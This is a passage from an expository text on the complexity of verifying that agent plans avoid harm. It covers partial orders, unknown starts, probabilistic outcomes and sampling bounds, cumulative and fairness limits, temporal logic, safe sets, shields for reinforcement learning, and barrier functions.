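David Chapman missed the difference in his 1987 paper *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, which introduced an earlier test of this kind. He gave a criterion for when a fact is necessarily true and claimed that swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout gives the criterion for when it is possibly true. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, show that the swapped version is wrong. In one of their examples, block A stands on the table, one step puts it on block B, and another takes it off B. The robot can't take A off B before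 putting it there, so A can't end up on B. By the swapped criterion, however, A may end up on B, because the stacking step may come last.

The reason is that preconditions which each hold in some order may not all hold in the same order, whereas preconditions which each hold in every order always hold together.

The swapped criterion is still useful for safety checks because it never misses a harm that some executable order would produce, though it can report that a harm is possible when it isn't.

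Chapman also proved that necessary truth becomes hard to decide once steps can have conditional effects, and many researchers attributed the difficulty to the conditions. Kambhampati and Nau argue that the result depends just as much on his assumption that such steps can always run. An agent that halts when a precondition fails is therefore easier to check than one that carries on, and it is also more cautious, as long as halting is safe.

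They also find that a plan is hard to check when a step leaves open which object it uses, as in "put the drum in a free bay". If the number of objects is finite, checking what is necessarily true is co-NP-hard even when every step is unconditional.

### Reducing the number of orders

The simplest remedy is to fix more of the order, though this makes some agents wait. If the four agents all wait for one another after their second step, the number of possible orders falls from 11.7 billion to 931 million. If every order of the first part also leads to the same state, the checker can check the two parts separately, which takes only 2,520 runs for the first part and 369,600 for the second.

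Even without extra waiting, the checker can avoid running orders one by one. Each agent has completed between zero and five steps at any moment, so there are only $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations of progress. The checker can store the possible states at each combination and merge duplicates, as it did for sub-plans. The more often different orders lead to the same state, the more work this saves.

A designer can also restrict conditional effects. Nebel and Bäckström sketch a polynomial-time test which requires that each conditional effect either occurs in every order or has a condition that no order can satisfy. The test accepts only valid plans but rejects some valid ones whose effects vary harmlessly with the order.

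### Not knowing the starting state

Suppose the workshop robot's plan is only to fill the bath and wash the parts, and nobody knows whether the window is open or the fan is on. There are four possible starting states, and the cleaner falls ill in the one where the window is shut and the fan is off. With $k$ unknown yes-or-no facts, there can be up to $2^k$ starting states, which is also the number of sub-plans in a plan of $k$ actions.

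Checking that a fixed sequence of actions works from every possible start is co-NP-complete when effects can be conditional. One start from which the plan fails is enough to show that it doesn't meet this requirement. To prove hardness, one can leave the switch positions unknown and use a plan with only the interlock tests and the gas-releasing routine. Finding a plan that works from every start is harder still, and is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for plans of polynomial length, compared with NP-complete when the start is known.

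A common shortcut is to simulate the plan once, marking each fact as true, false or *unknown*. If an effect depends on an unknown condition, its result becomes unknown too, unless the effect would change nothing. This takes polynomial time and never approves a bad plan if the checker treats "unknown" as a failure. Researchers call one version the *0-approximation*.

The shortcut can't reason by cases. Suppose a lever is either left or right, and a heater has two buttons. One turns the heater off if the lever is left, and the other turns it off if the lever is right. A robot that presses both always turns the heater off, but the shortcut marks the heater as unknown after each press. Running the plan once for each position of the lever gives the correct result.

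Son and Tu, at New Mexico State University, give a condition under which the 0-approximation is exact. They also give a polynomial-time method for finding a *decisive set*, a set of unknown facts that makes the approximation exact if the checker runs it once for each combination of their values. If 3 out of 30 unknown facts are decisive, the checker needs eight runs instead of about a billion. In a hard case, the decisive set may contain nearly all the unknown facts, so the method saves little work.

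Having the robot sense a fact before acting doesn't necessarily make the plan easier to check. If the plan has the robot do one thing when the window is open and another when it is shut, checking in advance has to cover both branches, so the total number of starting states stays the same. Sensing helps if the plan stops on a bad reading or if the checker waits for the reading. A workshop robot that goes ahead only when the window is open leaves two starting states to check, and both are safe. If the checker waits for ten readings, it has to cover only one in 1,024 of the original starting states. The plan then also depends on the sensor being right and on nobody shutting the window afterwards.

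### When actions have uncertain outcomes

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the example of a sand castle in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. A plan that digs twice and then builds has a 75% chance of producing a moat, so it succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.4375$. A plan that checks for a moat after each dig, and builds once there is one or after three digs, succeeds more often (with probability 0.469) and needs fewer digs (1.75 on average).

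To calculate such figures exactly, a checker keeps a probability for each state and updates all of them after each action. This is quick for the castle, which has only four states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, which a computer can still handle, but 60 give about $10^{18}$.

For models described by facts, Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability is complete for a class called **PP**. A typical PP question is whether *most* assignments satisfy a formula. PP contains both NP and co-NP and lies inside PSPACE.

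A plan with only one action is enough for the proof. The action sets each variable of a formula by a separate coin flip, then tests the clauses. The plan's chance of success is above one half exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

When the start is unknown or the order is open, one bad run is enough to show that the plan fails the check. When a rule limits the *probability* of harm, one bad run shows only that the probability isn't zero, and the checker must add up the probabilities of all the bad runs. If coin flips set the two switches in the gas example, the start-up routine releases gas with probability 1/4, because only "both off" passes all three interlocks. Calculating that probability requires knowing that the other three combinations don't release gas. With fifty switches, proving that most combinations are harmful by listing them would take over 560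 trillion entries, and nobody knows a short proof that works in general.

The wording of the rule therefore affects how hard it is to check. A rule that allows at most a 1% chance of harm sounds more lenient than one that requires harm to be impossible, but checking it is a counting problem rather than a co-NP problem.

A plan can have both an open order and uncertain outcomes. Littman and colleagues consider a castle plan with three digging steps and two building steps, which can follow two different patterns. Someone who evaluates it has to say whether the worst order, the best or the average counts:

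| Order that counts | Chance of a castle | Complexity of the check in general |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 65.6% | co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |
| Average | 66.1% | PP-complete |
| Best | 67.2% | NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete |

The superscript means that the checker can also get immediate answers to PP questions. For the worst order, for example, the evidence against a plan is an order whose chance of success is too low, but confirming that the chance is too low is itself a PP question. The average over all orders is easier to check because the checker can treat the order as one more random outcome. For a safety rule, however, the worst order is usually what matters, and the average assumes that all orders are equally likely.

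### Estimating the chance of harm by sampling

One random run of a plan is as easy to simulate as an ordinary run, since the computer only has to draw an outcome for each uncertain effect. A checker can make many independent runs and count how many end in harm. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the plan's length.

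This is consistent with the hardness result because the estimate has a margin of error. If the limit is 1% and the estimate is 0.2% with a small margin, the checker can approve the plan. But if the true value is extremely close to the limit, sampling would take too many runs to show whether the plan is within it. For a formula with fifty variables, a checker would need around $10^{30}$ runs to tell whether exactly half the assignments satisfy it or one more than half.

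An error of one percentage point is small if a harm happens in a fifth of all runs, but it makes the estimate useless if the harm happens in one run in a million. The next table shows what 10,000 runs reveal about harms of different frequencies. The last column gives the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of harm to within a tenth of its true value, with 95% confidence.

| True chance of harm | Harmful runs expected in 10,000 | Chance of seeing none | Runs needed |
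|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | practically zero | 1,500 |
| 1% | 100 | practically zero | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99% | 380 million |

People usually tolerate severe harms only if they are very rare, so sampling is least informative about the most severe harms. A workshop might accept stained parts in 1% of runs, and a few tens of thousands of simulated runs can check that limit. If it accepts a death in at most one run in a billion, it needs about three billion simulated runs without a death to be 95% confident that the plan meets the limit. At 5,000 runs a second, that takes about a week.

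Anyone who reports a sampled result should give the number of runs, the number that ended in harm, and the resulting bound, for example "no harm in 10,000 runs, so with 95% confidence the chance of harm is below 0.03%". The bound accounts only for sampling error. If the model assumes that a valve sticks once in a thousand uses and the real valve sticks once in fifty, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

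Sampling also needs probabilities, and an unknown starting state has none unless somebody supplies them. A checker can choose the window's position by a coin flip, but that doesn't make the window open half the time. The checker should assume the worst case for facts that are merely unknown, and sample only the outcomes whose frequencies somebody has measured.

A checker can estimate the chance of a rare harm with far fewer runs when the failure that must come first is known. Suppose a gas sensor fails in one run out of 1,000, and a tenth of those failures lead to an injury, for an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. The checker should expect only one injury in 10,000 ordinary runs. If it makes the sensor fail in all 10,000, it should see about 1,000 injuries and can estimate the injury rate after a failure as 10%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying by the failure rate gives an overall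 chance of between 0.0094% and 0.0106%. The checker must also rule out injuries when the sensor works, which takes one ordinary simulation if the sensor is the only source of chance.

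## Harm that adds up over many steps

Some rules limit a total, such as the solvent vapour a workshop releases in a day or the radiation a worker receives in a year. A plan can break such a rule even if no single step looks excessive, but that alone doesn't make the check hard.

Suppose each of twelve steps releases 9 units of vapour. One rule allows at most 10 units per step, and another allows at most 100 over the whole plan. Every step passes the first rule. To check the second, the checker adds up the releases during an ordinary simulation. The total is 99 after step 11 and 108 after step 12, so the plan fails at the last step. (A monitor that counts while the robot works reports the breach only once it has happened, so a process that can't stop at once needs an earlier alarm.)

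### Adding memory to the state

An ordinary state doesn't record how much vapour the robot has released so far, so it isn't enough for checking a limit on the total. The modeller can add a variable, *total*, with the values 0 to 100 and "over". One value is enough for every amount above the limit, as long as nothing can reduce the total. An action that releases 9 units gets conditional effects such as "if total = 27, then total = 36". The modeller can give the fact "total = over" a negative value, like any other harm, so that a checker can apply do-no-harm to it.

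Checking some rules requires memory but no counting. Suppose a robot that has handled solvent must wash its gripper before it touches food. A variable with three values is enough to check this rule. Handling solvent changes *clean* to *dirty*, washing changes *dirty* back to *clean*, and touching food changes *dirty* to *violated*, which is permanent. A device with finitely many memory values and a fixed way of updating them is called a *finite automaton*.

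In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) study functions that give each affected person a score based on the whole history, and prove when finite memory is enough to compute them. It is enough exactly when the scores have finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A running total meets this condition if it is capped, but not if it can grow without limit.

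A checker needs little memory to follow one run, because each total is one more number to store. It needs far more when it has to consider every state a system might reach, because any value of one total can occur with any value of another. One total with 102 possible values multiplies the number of states by up to 102, three such totals by up to about a million, and five by up to about 11 billion.

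### Temporal rules for one run and for all runs

Researchers often write more complicated rules about runs in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Metric* temporal logic also allows time limits, as in "whenever the robot spills solvent, it wipes the floor within two steps".

Bundala and Ouaknine (2013), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, describe a simple way to check one finished run. The checker makes a table with a row for each part of the rule and a column for each step, then fills it in, starting with the simplest parts. Here is the table for a six-step run with spills at steps 2 and 5 and a wipe at step 4:

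| Part of the rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spill | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| wipe | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| wipe now or within two steps | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| no spill, or wipe within two steps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| the row above holds from here on | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The bottom row has "no" at step 1, so the run breaks the rule. It does so because of the second spill, whose deadline falls after step 6. The checker should therefore confirm that the run ends at step 6 and doesn't continue past what has been recorded so far.

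Checking a run of 10,000 steps against a rule with 20 parts requires filling in 200,000 table entries, which a computer can do almost instantly. The method still takes polynomial time when the rule includes time limits.

Rules that compare numbers can be harder to check. *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (Feng, Lohrey and Quaas, 2014) studies runs in which every step carries a number, such as a running total. If a rule only limits how much the number changes between two points, checking one run still takes polynomial time. If a rule can store any number of values and compare later ones with them, checking even a single run is PSPACE-complete. With $r$ stored values and a run of $n$ steps, each part of the rule may need $n^r$ entries per step, so a designer should keep $r$ small.

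Checking *every* run of a system is much harder. Suppose a delivery robot passes twenty forks, and at each one it takes the left or the right corridor before the two meet again. The robot picks up any chemicals in the corridors it takes, but it must never collect all the ingredients of an explosive. The building has only forty corridors, but they form about a million routes.

This problem is co-NP-complete, as another translation from 3-SAT shows. Each fork stands for a variable, and each ingredient stands for a clause and lies in the corridors that make that clause true. *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations* (2015) notes that hardness proofs usually rely on such structures, which have few places but exponentially many paths between them.

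*The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) restates results that Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985. Deciding whether *some* run satisfies a rule is NP-complete if "eventually" is the only temporal operator, and PSPACE-complete if the rule can also use "next" or "until". Deciding whether *every* run satisfies the rule is co-NP-complete in the first case and PSPACE-complete in the second. In practice the rule is often short and the system large, and the running time of the standard method grows exponentially only with the length of the rule.

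The difficulty of the check also depends on whether the system ever stops. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies rules about finite runs. If every run of the system ends, the check is PSPACE-complete. If the system runs forever, a run satisfies the rule when some initial part of it does, so a counterexample is an endless run in which every initial part violates the rule. The check then needs exponential memory in the worst case. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that programs that design strategies produce ones that terminate.

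Wording rules in terms of the past can also make checking easier for systems that run forever. According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), checking is PSPACE-complete for a logic built from rules about the past, such as "the robot has washed since it last handled solvent", but needs exponential memory for a similar logic built from rules about the future.

Feng and colleagues report that if a system has a counter without a cap, no algorithm can check all the system's runs against every metric rule about the counter's value. Capping the counter removes this obstacle because the system then has finitely many states.

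### Totals that depend on choice or chance

A total is also hard to check when the checker must consider which steps the agent might leave out. Suppose a robot's plan gives a patient forty doses of different sizes, and the patient falls ill if the total is below 490 or above 510 milligrams. The full plan gives 700 milligrams, so the patient falls ill, as they would with no doses. Under the do-no-harm principle, the illness counts as avoidable if some of the doses add up to between 490 and 510 milligrams.

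This is a form of the *subset-sum* problem, which is NP-complete. But the numbers here are small, so the checker can carry states forward and merge sub-plans that give the same total. With totals from 0 to 510, plus "over", it needs about 20,000 entries to cover a trillion sub-plans.

The same method works when the amounts are random. Suppose each of the twelve steps releases either 9 or 7 units, with equal probability. There are 4,096 possible runs but only 13 possible totals. The plan exceeds 100 units if at least nine steps release 9 units, which has a probability of 299/4,096, or about 7.3%. The method stops helping when the possible amounts are very different, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, because every run can then have a different total.

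In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study how hard it is in general to decide whether a total cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability. If the agent has choices, the question is whether some *policy*, a way of choosing actions, achieves this. Their models list every state explicitly, and the difficulty comes from large costs written in ordinary digits.

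| Model | Can states repeat? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | no | PP-complete |
| Chance only | yes | in PSPACE, and at least as hard as PosSLP |
| Chance and choice | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance and choice | yes | EXP-complete |

PosSLP asks whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive number. It is hard because repeated multiplication can produce numbers too long to write out. EXP is the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. It is provably larger than P, so the problem in the last row has no polynomial-time method even if P = NP. That problem covers budgets with combined conditions, such as "at most 40, or between 60 and 80". Haase and Kiefer left open whether a single upper limit is equally hard.

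The complexity classes for models with choice stay the same if the question is whether *every* policy stays within budget. A checker has to answer this question if it can't predict the agent's choices.

One of Haase and Kiefer's examples shows why an agent may need to remember how much it has spent. The budget is 5, and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that always costs 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If it always picks the same action, it stays within budget half the time. If it takes the fixed cost after spending 1 and gambles after spending 3, it stays within budget three-quarters of the time.

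For moderate budgets, a checker can practically get an exact answer by adding a capped running total to each state. The work grows polynomially with the budget, but not with its number of digits, so this is easy for a budget of 100 but not for a trillion. Rounding can help with large budgets. If the limit is a million units and the checker rounds each release up to the next thousand, it needs to track only about a thousand totals. Over a forty-step plan, rounding overstates the final total by less than 40,000 units, so the checker may reject plans that use more than 96% of the limit, but it never approves one that exceeds it.

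### Limits on the average

Designers often limit the *expected* total instead, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. A model in which an agent pursues a goal under such limits is called a *constrained Markov decision process*. The expected total is the sum of the expected amounts at each step, so the checker doesn't have to keep a record of earlier steps. When the model lists its states explicitly, linear programming can minimise an expected total in polynomial time.

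However, a limit on the average allows individual runs to exceed it. Suppose a process releases 50 units nine times out of ten and 500 units otherwise. Its expected release is $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 500 = 95$, which is within a limit of 100, yet one run in ten releases five times the limit.

A limit on the average can even favour the policy that exceeds the budget more often. In Haase and Kiefer's example, always taking the fixed amount has an expected total of 5, so it passes an average limit of 5, although it exceeds the budget in half of all runs. The policy that stays within the budget in three-quarters of runs has an expected total of 5.25, so it fails. Its overruns are less frequent but larger, with a total that can reach 9, while the other policy's total never exceeds 6. The policy that fails the average limit is safer if any total above 5 kills somebody, but the other may be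 better if the damage grows with every unit.

A limit on the average total makes sense for a harm that adds up across many runs, such as the yearly emissions of a thousand similar machines. It can also protect single runs if it is strict enough. For totals that can't be negative, the chance of reaching 100 is at most the expected total divided by 100 (Markov's inequality). If the expected total is 1, the chance is at most 1%, but if it is 95, the bound is 95%, which is too weak to give a single run much protection.

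### Several agents under one limit

If twelve robots each release 9 units and each has its own limit of 10, they all comply, but together they release 108. Suppose each robot also checks its own actions against the do-no-harm rule, with harm defined as a total above 100. If any one robot released nothing, the total would be 99, so each robot's release makes the difference between harm and no harm, and all twelve plans fail the check.

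If a thirteenth robot joins them, the total rises to 117. Removing any one robot would still leave 108, so the harm seems unavoidable when each plan is checked alone. Adding another polluter has therefore made all thirteen plans permissible. A joint check finds the fault, because removing any two robots lowers the total to 99.

The modeller can also fix this by treating each unit above the limit as a separate harm ("at least 101", "at least 102", and so on). If one robot stays idle, the harms from "at least 109" to "at least 117" disappear, so its plan fails because of the nine units it contributed.

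A simpler solution is to divide the limit in advance. If twelve robots may release 8 units each, their total can't exceed 96, and each robot needs to check only its own releases, but one robot can't use what another leaves over. Without such shares, a robot has to consider what the others might do. Grandi, Lorini and Parker point out in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* that a joint plan for all agents produces one history, while one agent's plan is compatible with many. A cautious agent judges its plan by the worst of these histories.

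### Fairness over time

Fairness often depends on running totals too, one for each person or group. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways of sharing 80,000 vaccine doses between countries A and B over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both schedules give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three. If the disease spreads during those months, equal final totals don't make up for B's delay.

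They distinguish rules by when the checker compares the totals. A *long-term* rule compares them only at the end, a *periodic* rule at regular intervals, and an *anytime* rule after every step. A *bounded* rule compares them whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses. The first vaccine schedule passes a long-term rule but fails a monthly one. If the shipments alternated between A and B, they would pass a check every two months but still fail a monthly one.

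A single fairness score for each date can hide who is losing out. Being behind one month and ahead the next may balance out, while being behind in both does not. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define a person's overall unfairness as

$$\sum_{t} \left( U_{i,t} - \overline{U}_t \right),$$

where $U_{i,t}$ is what person $i$ has received by time $t$ and $\overline{U}_t$ is the average over everyone. For the first vaccine schedule, B's monthly figures are −10,000, −20,000, −10,000 and 0. They add up to −40,000, even though B ends with as many doses as A.

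A plan can also satisfy equality alone by giving nobody anything. Grandi and colleagues describe a childcare robot that looks after two children and has one toy. If equality ranks above making sure each child has a toy, the best plan is for the robot to keep the toy.

Their temporal-logic formula for equality also shows why counters are useful. To express "this child has at least $n$ toys", it lists every possible set of $n$ toys. This is manageable with four toys, but "at least 10 out of 20" requires listing 184,756 sets. A counter for each child needs only 21 values.

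Over long periods, exact counters also become a burden. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that the number of combinations grows with the length of the run and exponentially with the number of people. They propose to let the past fade. At each step, the old total is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 before the new amount $u_t$ is added:

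$$Z_t = \gamma Z_{t-1} + u_t.$$

If nobody receives more than $u_{\max}$ per step, each person's discounted total is at most $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, however long the run. Suppose five people each receive at most 1 unit per step. After 1,000 steps, their exact totals, rounded to whole units, can take about $10^{15}$ combinations of values. Discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ keeps each total below 10, which leaves about 100,000 combinations. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with discounted totals but failed with exact totals as the runs grew longer.

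They justify discounting partly with psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs. This is a reasonable basis for sharing out benefits but a weaker one for limiting injuries. A worker who suffers one unit of permanent lung damage a day has 1,000 units after 1,000 days, while the total discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$ stays below 10. Discounting suits harms that fade. If the body clears a tenth of a toxin each day, the same $\gamma$ gives the amount still in the body.

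### Choosing the quantity, the window and the starting balance

A total is useful only if it closely tracks the harm. Ten workers who each inhale 9 units have the same total as one worker who inhales 90, but the single worker may die. The modeller then needs a total for each worker. Emissions can also be a poor substitute for exposure, since 50 units released in an empty room may do less damage than 5 released beside somebody's face.

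The next choice is the counting period. A limit of 40 units per calendar week allows a robot to release 40 on Sunday and another 40 on Monday. A rolling limit, which applies to any seven consecutive days, prevents this but needs more memory. If the robot releases between 0 and 10 whole units a day, a checker for the calendar limit has to distinguish at most 42 totals on each of seven weekdays, or 294 combinations. A checker for the rolling limit has to track the amounts for the last six days, which can have about 1.8 million combinations. Checking a single run only requires storing those six numbers, so the extra memory matters only when a checker has to cover many runs.

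Even under a rolling limit, long-run harm can keep growing. A robot that releases 40 units every week for ten years never exceeds the limit, but it releases about 20,800 units in total. If the substance doesn't break down, the rule also needs a lifetime limit, with a counter that never resets.

The counter's starting value can matter as much as the limit. If the counter starts at zero for every plan, an agent can split the twelve-step plan into two six-step plans. Each releases 54 units and passes, but together they still release 108. The count therefore has to carry over from one plan to the next, and to any replacement robot that takes over the work.

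The right total to carry over also depends on what the limit is for. Suppose 100 units of a pollutant in a room's air are dangerous and 95 are already there. A robot that adds 9 pushes the total over the limit, no matter who released the rest. Counting only the robot's own 9 units against the limit would miss this.

Carrying over the full balance can be unreasonable when the constraint is fairness. In Kumar and Yeoh's example, Alice receives resources alone for ten steps before Bob joins. Allocating by exact totals would give Bob everything until he caught up, even though nobody had treated him unfairly while he was absent. Starting Bob's total at Alice's current level avoids this, but it would be wrong if Bob had been there all along and somebody had kept him off the list.

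## Harm that comes after the last chance to prevent it

For a process that can't stop at once, the difficulty is working out how early the alarm has to come.

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises by one unit per step while a valve is open, and the tank bursts at 7. Closing the valve takes three steps, during which the pressure keeps rising. A robot with a perfect gauge checks after every step that the pressure is below 7. It has to order the valve to close at 3 or below, because if it gives the order at 4, the pressure reaches 7 just as the valve shuts. If the robot hasn't given the order before the pressure reaches 4, the burst is inevitable, but the check still passes at 4, 5 and 6. The *point of no return* is the step from 3 to 4 without an order to close the valve.

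Looking one step ahead hardly helps. A checker that tests only whether the next step would burst the tank approves waiting at 3, 4 and 5, and rejects it only at 6. It would have to look four steps ahead to reject waiting at 3, which makes the burst unavoidable. A slower valve would require looking further ahead, so no fixed number of steps works for every process.

### Working backwards from the burst

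The *safe set* contains the states from which the agent can still avoid harm for good. To compute it for the tank, the state has to include the valve's progress as well as the pressure. The valve can be open, two steps from closed, one step from closed, or closed. With pressures from 0 to 6, that makes 28 states in which the tank is intact. (An order given at pressure 3 leads to pressure 4 with two steps to go. Once closed, the valve stays closed and the pressure stays constant.)

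The computation starts with all 28 states and repeatedly removes any state where every available action leads to a burst or to a state already removed.

| Round | States removed | States left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure 6, unless the valve is closed | 25 |
| 2 | pressure 5, with the valve open or two steps from closed | 23 |
| 3 | pressure 4, with the valve open | 22 |
| 4 | none | 22 |

With the valve open, only pressures 0 to 3 remain. The same procedure works for any system with finitely many states. Let $S_0$ be the set of states without harm. Then

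$$S_{k+1} = \{\, s \in S_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } S_k \,\}.$$

The computation stops when a round removes nothing. Each remaining state then has an action that is certain to lead to another remaining state, so the agent can stay in the set forever. The set is also the largest possible safe set, because bad luck or a hostile environment can force a harm from any removed state, whatever the agent does.

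A checker can now approve a step if every state it could lead to next is in the safe set, and refuse it otherwise. In the tank example, the checker approves waiting at pressure 2 but refuses it at pressure 3, where it allows only closing. It doesn't have to check later steps in advance, because the backward computation already took them into account when it produced the safe set.

The fire-door plan, in which a robot locks the door and then sounds the alarm, shows how this check differs from running sub-plans. The sleeping man needs both an alarm and an unlocked door, and once the robot locks the door it has time to provide only one. Locking the door therefore leaves the safe set, and the checker rejects the plan at its first step. The checker also rejects doing nothing, since sounding the alarm would save him. The safe-set rule thus forbids harm through inaction, as the Asimovian principle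 does, and it has the same problem with dilemmas. In a trolley case the starting state is already outside the safe set, so the checker can't approve any action.

An agent in the safe set can avoid harm, but it may still have to act to do so. For example, a plan that ends with the valve open at pressure 3 ends inside the set, but the tank bursts if the robot then goes home. The last state of a plan should therefore pass a stricter test, that no harm follows if the agent does nothing more. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilat (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, use a similarly strict definition, in which a state is safe if no sequence of outside events can lead from it to a dead end, such as a ship running over an underwater robot. Their method limits the number of consecutive unsafe actions and looks for plans that get the robot from one safe state to the next despite the events.

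### Where the difficulty goes

The backward computation takes time polynomial in the number of states. But a model with $n$ yes-or-no variables has $2^n$ states, so the computation can be enormous even when the model's description is short.

This is probably unavoidable. Any planning task with $n$ such variables can be extended with an $n$-digit binary clock and a harm that occurs if the clock runs out before the robot reaches the goal. If the original task has a plan, it has one with fewer than $2^n$ steps, because a longer plan would visit some state twice and could be shortened. The starting state is therefore in the safe set exactly when the original task has a plan. Deciding whether a state is in the safe set is PSPACE-complete when every action has one definite outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, it is EXP-complete, so it certainly has no polynomial-time method. *Non-deterministic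 Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) cites the same class for planning with uncertain outcomes.

The work may still be worthwhile, because one computation serves every plan for the same system. A designer can also avoid it by guessing a smaller safe set and proving that it works. For the tank, let $p$ be the pressure and $r$ the number of further rises if the robot acts at once. So $r$ is 3 while the valve is open, and then 2, 1 and 0. The condition

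$$p + r \leq 6$$

is an *invariant*, meaning that a suitable controller can keep it true forever. Ordering the valve to close adds 1 to $p$ and subtracts 1 from $r$, as does every later step until it shuts. The proof would be no longer for a tank with a million pressure levels.

Checking a proposed invariant and controller means showing that the invariant holds at the start, that it rules out harm, and that the controller never breaks it. If the invariant and the controller are quick to evaluate, this check is in co-NP, because a single state where a condition fails is a short counterexample. The hard part is finding an invariant that allows useful work.

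A planner can also learn parts of the unsafe region as it searches. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied plans that must never make a given condition true. Simple pruning discards a state only once the condition holds, much like the check for "pressure below 7". Their programs also learn during the search which states necessarily lead to the condition. In a large experiment, these techniques often worked better than simple pruning or translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem.

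### Shields for learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from rewards by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a *shield* that sits between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

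The shield is computed by treating safety as a game between the environment and the agent. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of a simplified model, and the agent responds. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule, and the safe set consists of the states from which it can win.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow and no outflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres,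 because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule, however badly it learns, as long as the real environment fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

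Reviewers should check what the shield does when the environment does something the model rules out. In this construction, the game then counts as won and the shield allows every action. That is reasonable in the proof, which covers only behaviour the model allows, but it is a weakness in practice. In a real tank, an inflow of 3 litres a second should trigger an alarm and a fallback instead of disabling the shield.

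Shields also take a lot of computation when the agent can't observe the full state. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) concludes that shielding needs to scale better with problem size, and proposes dividing the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

### Reachability and barrier functions

Vehicles and robot arms have continuous positions and speeds, so engineers can't list their states. Instead, they describe the safe set with a function. Let $h(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, such as the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for a collision. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes

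$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \geq 0} \; h(x(t)),$$

which is the smallest future margin under the best possible control. If $V(x)$ is negative, no control can prevent a failure. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains, the states where $V(x) \geq 0$ therefore form the largest safe set.

For a car driving at speed $v$ towards a wall at distance $d$, with maximum braking $a$, the safe set is $d \geq v^2/(2a)$. At 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. A rule that only requires the car to be at least 10 metres from the wall would approve it at 39 metres, when a crash is already certain, and would stop a car that is 9 metres from the wall and reversing away. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) criticises rules based on current distance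 for both errors.

Few systems have such a simple formula, so a computer usually has to calculate $V$ on a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, the car needs 10,000 points. A drone with three coordinates of position and three of velocity needs a trillion. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of quantities, as it does with yes-or-no variables. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computation needed to find approximately the largest safe set grows this way.

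A *control barrier function* avoids this computation if somebody can find one. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative on a chosen safe set, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1.$$

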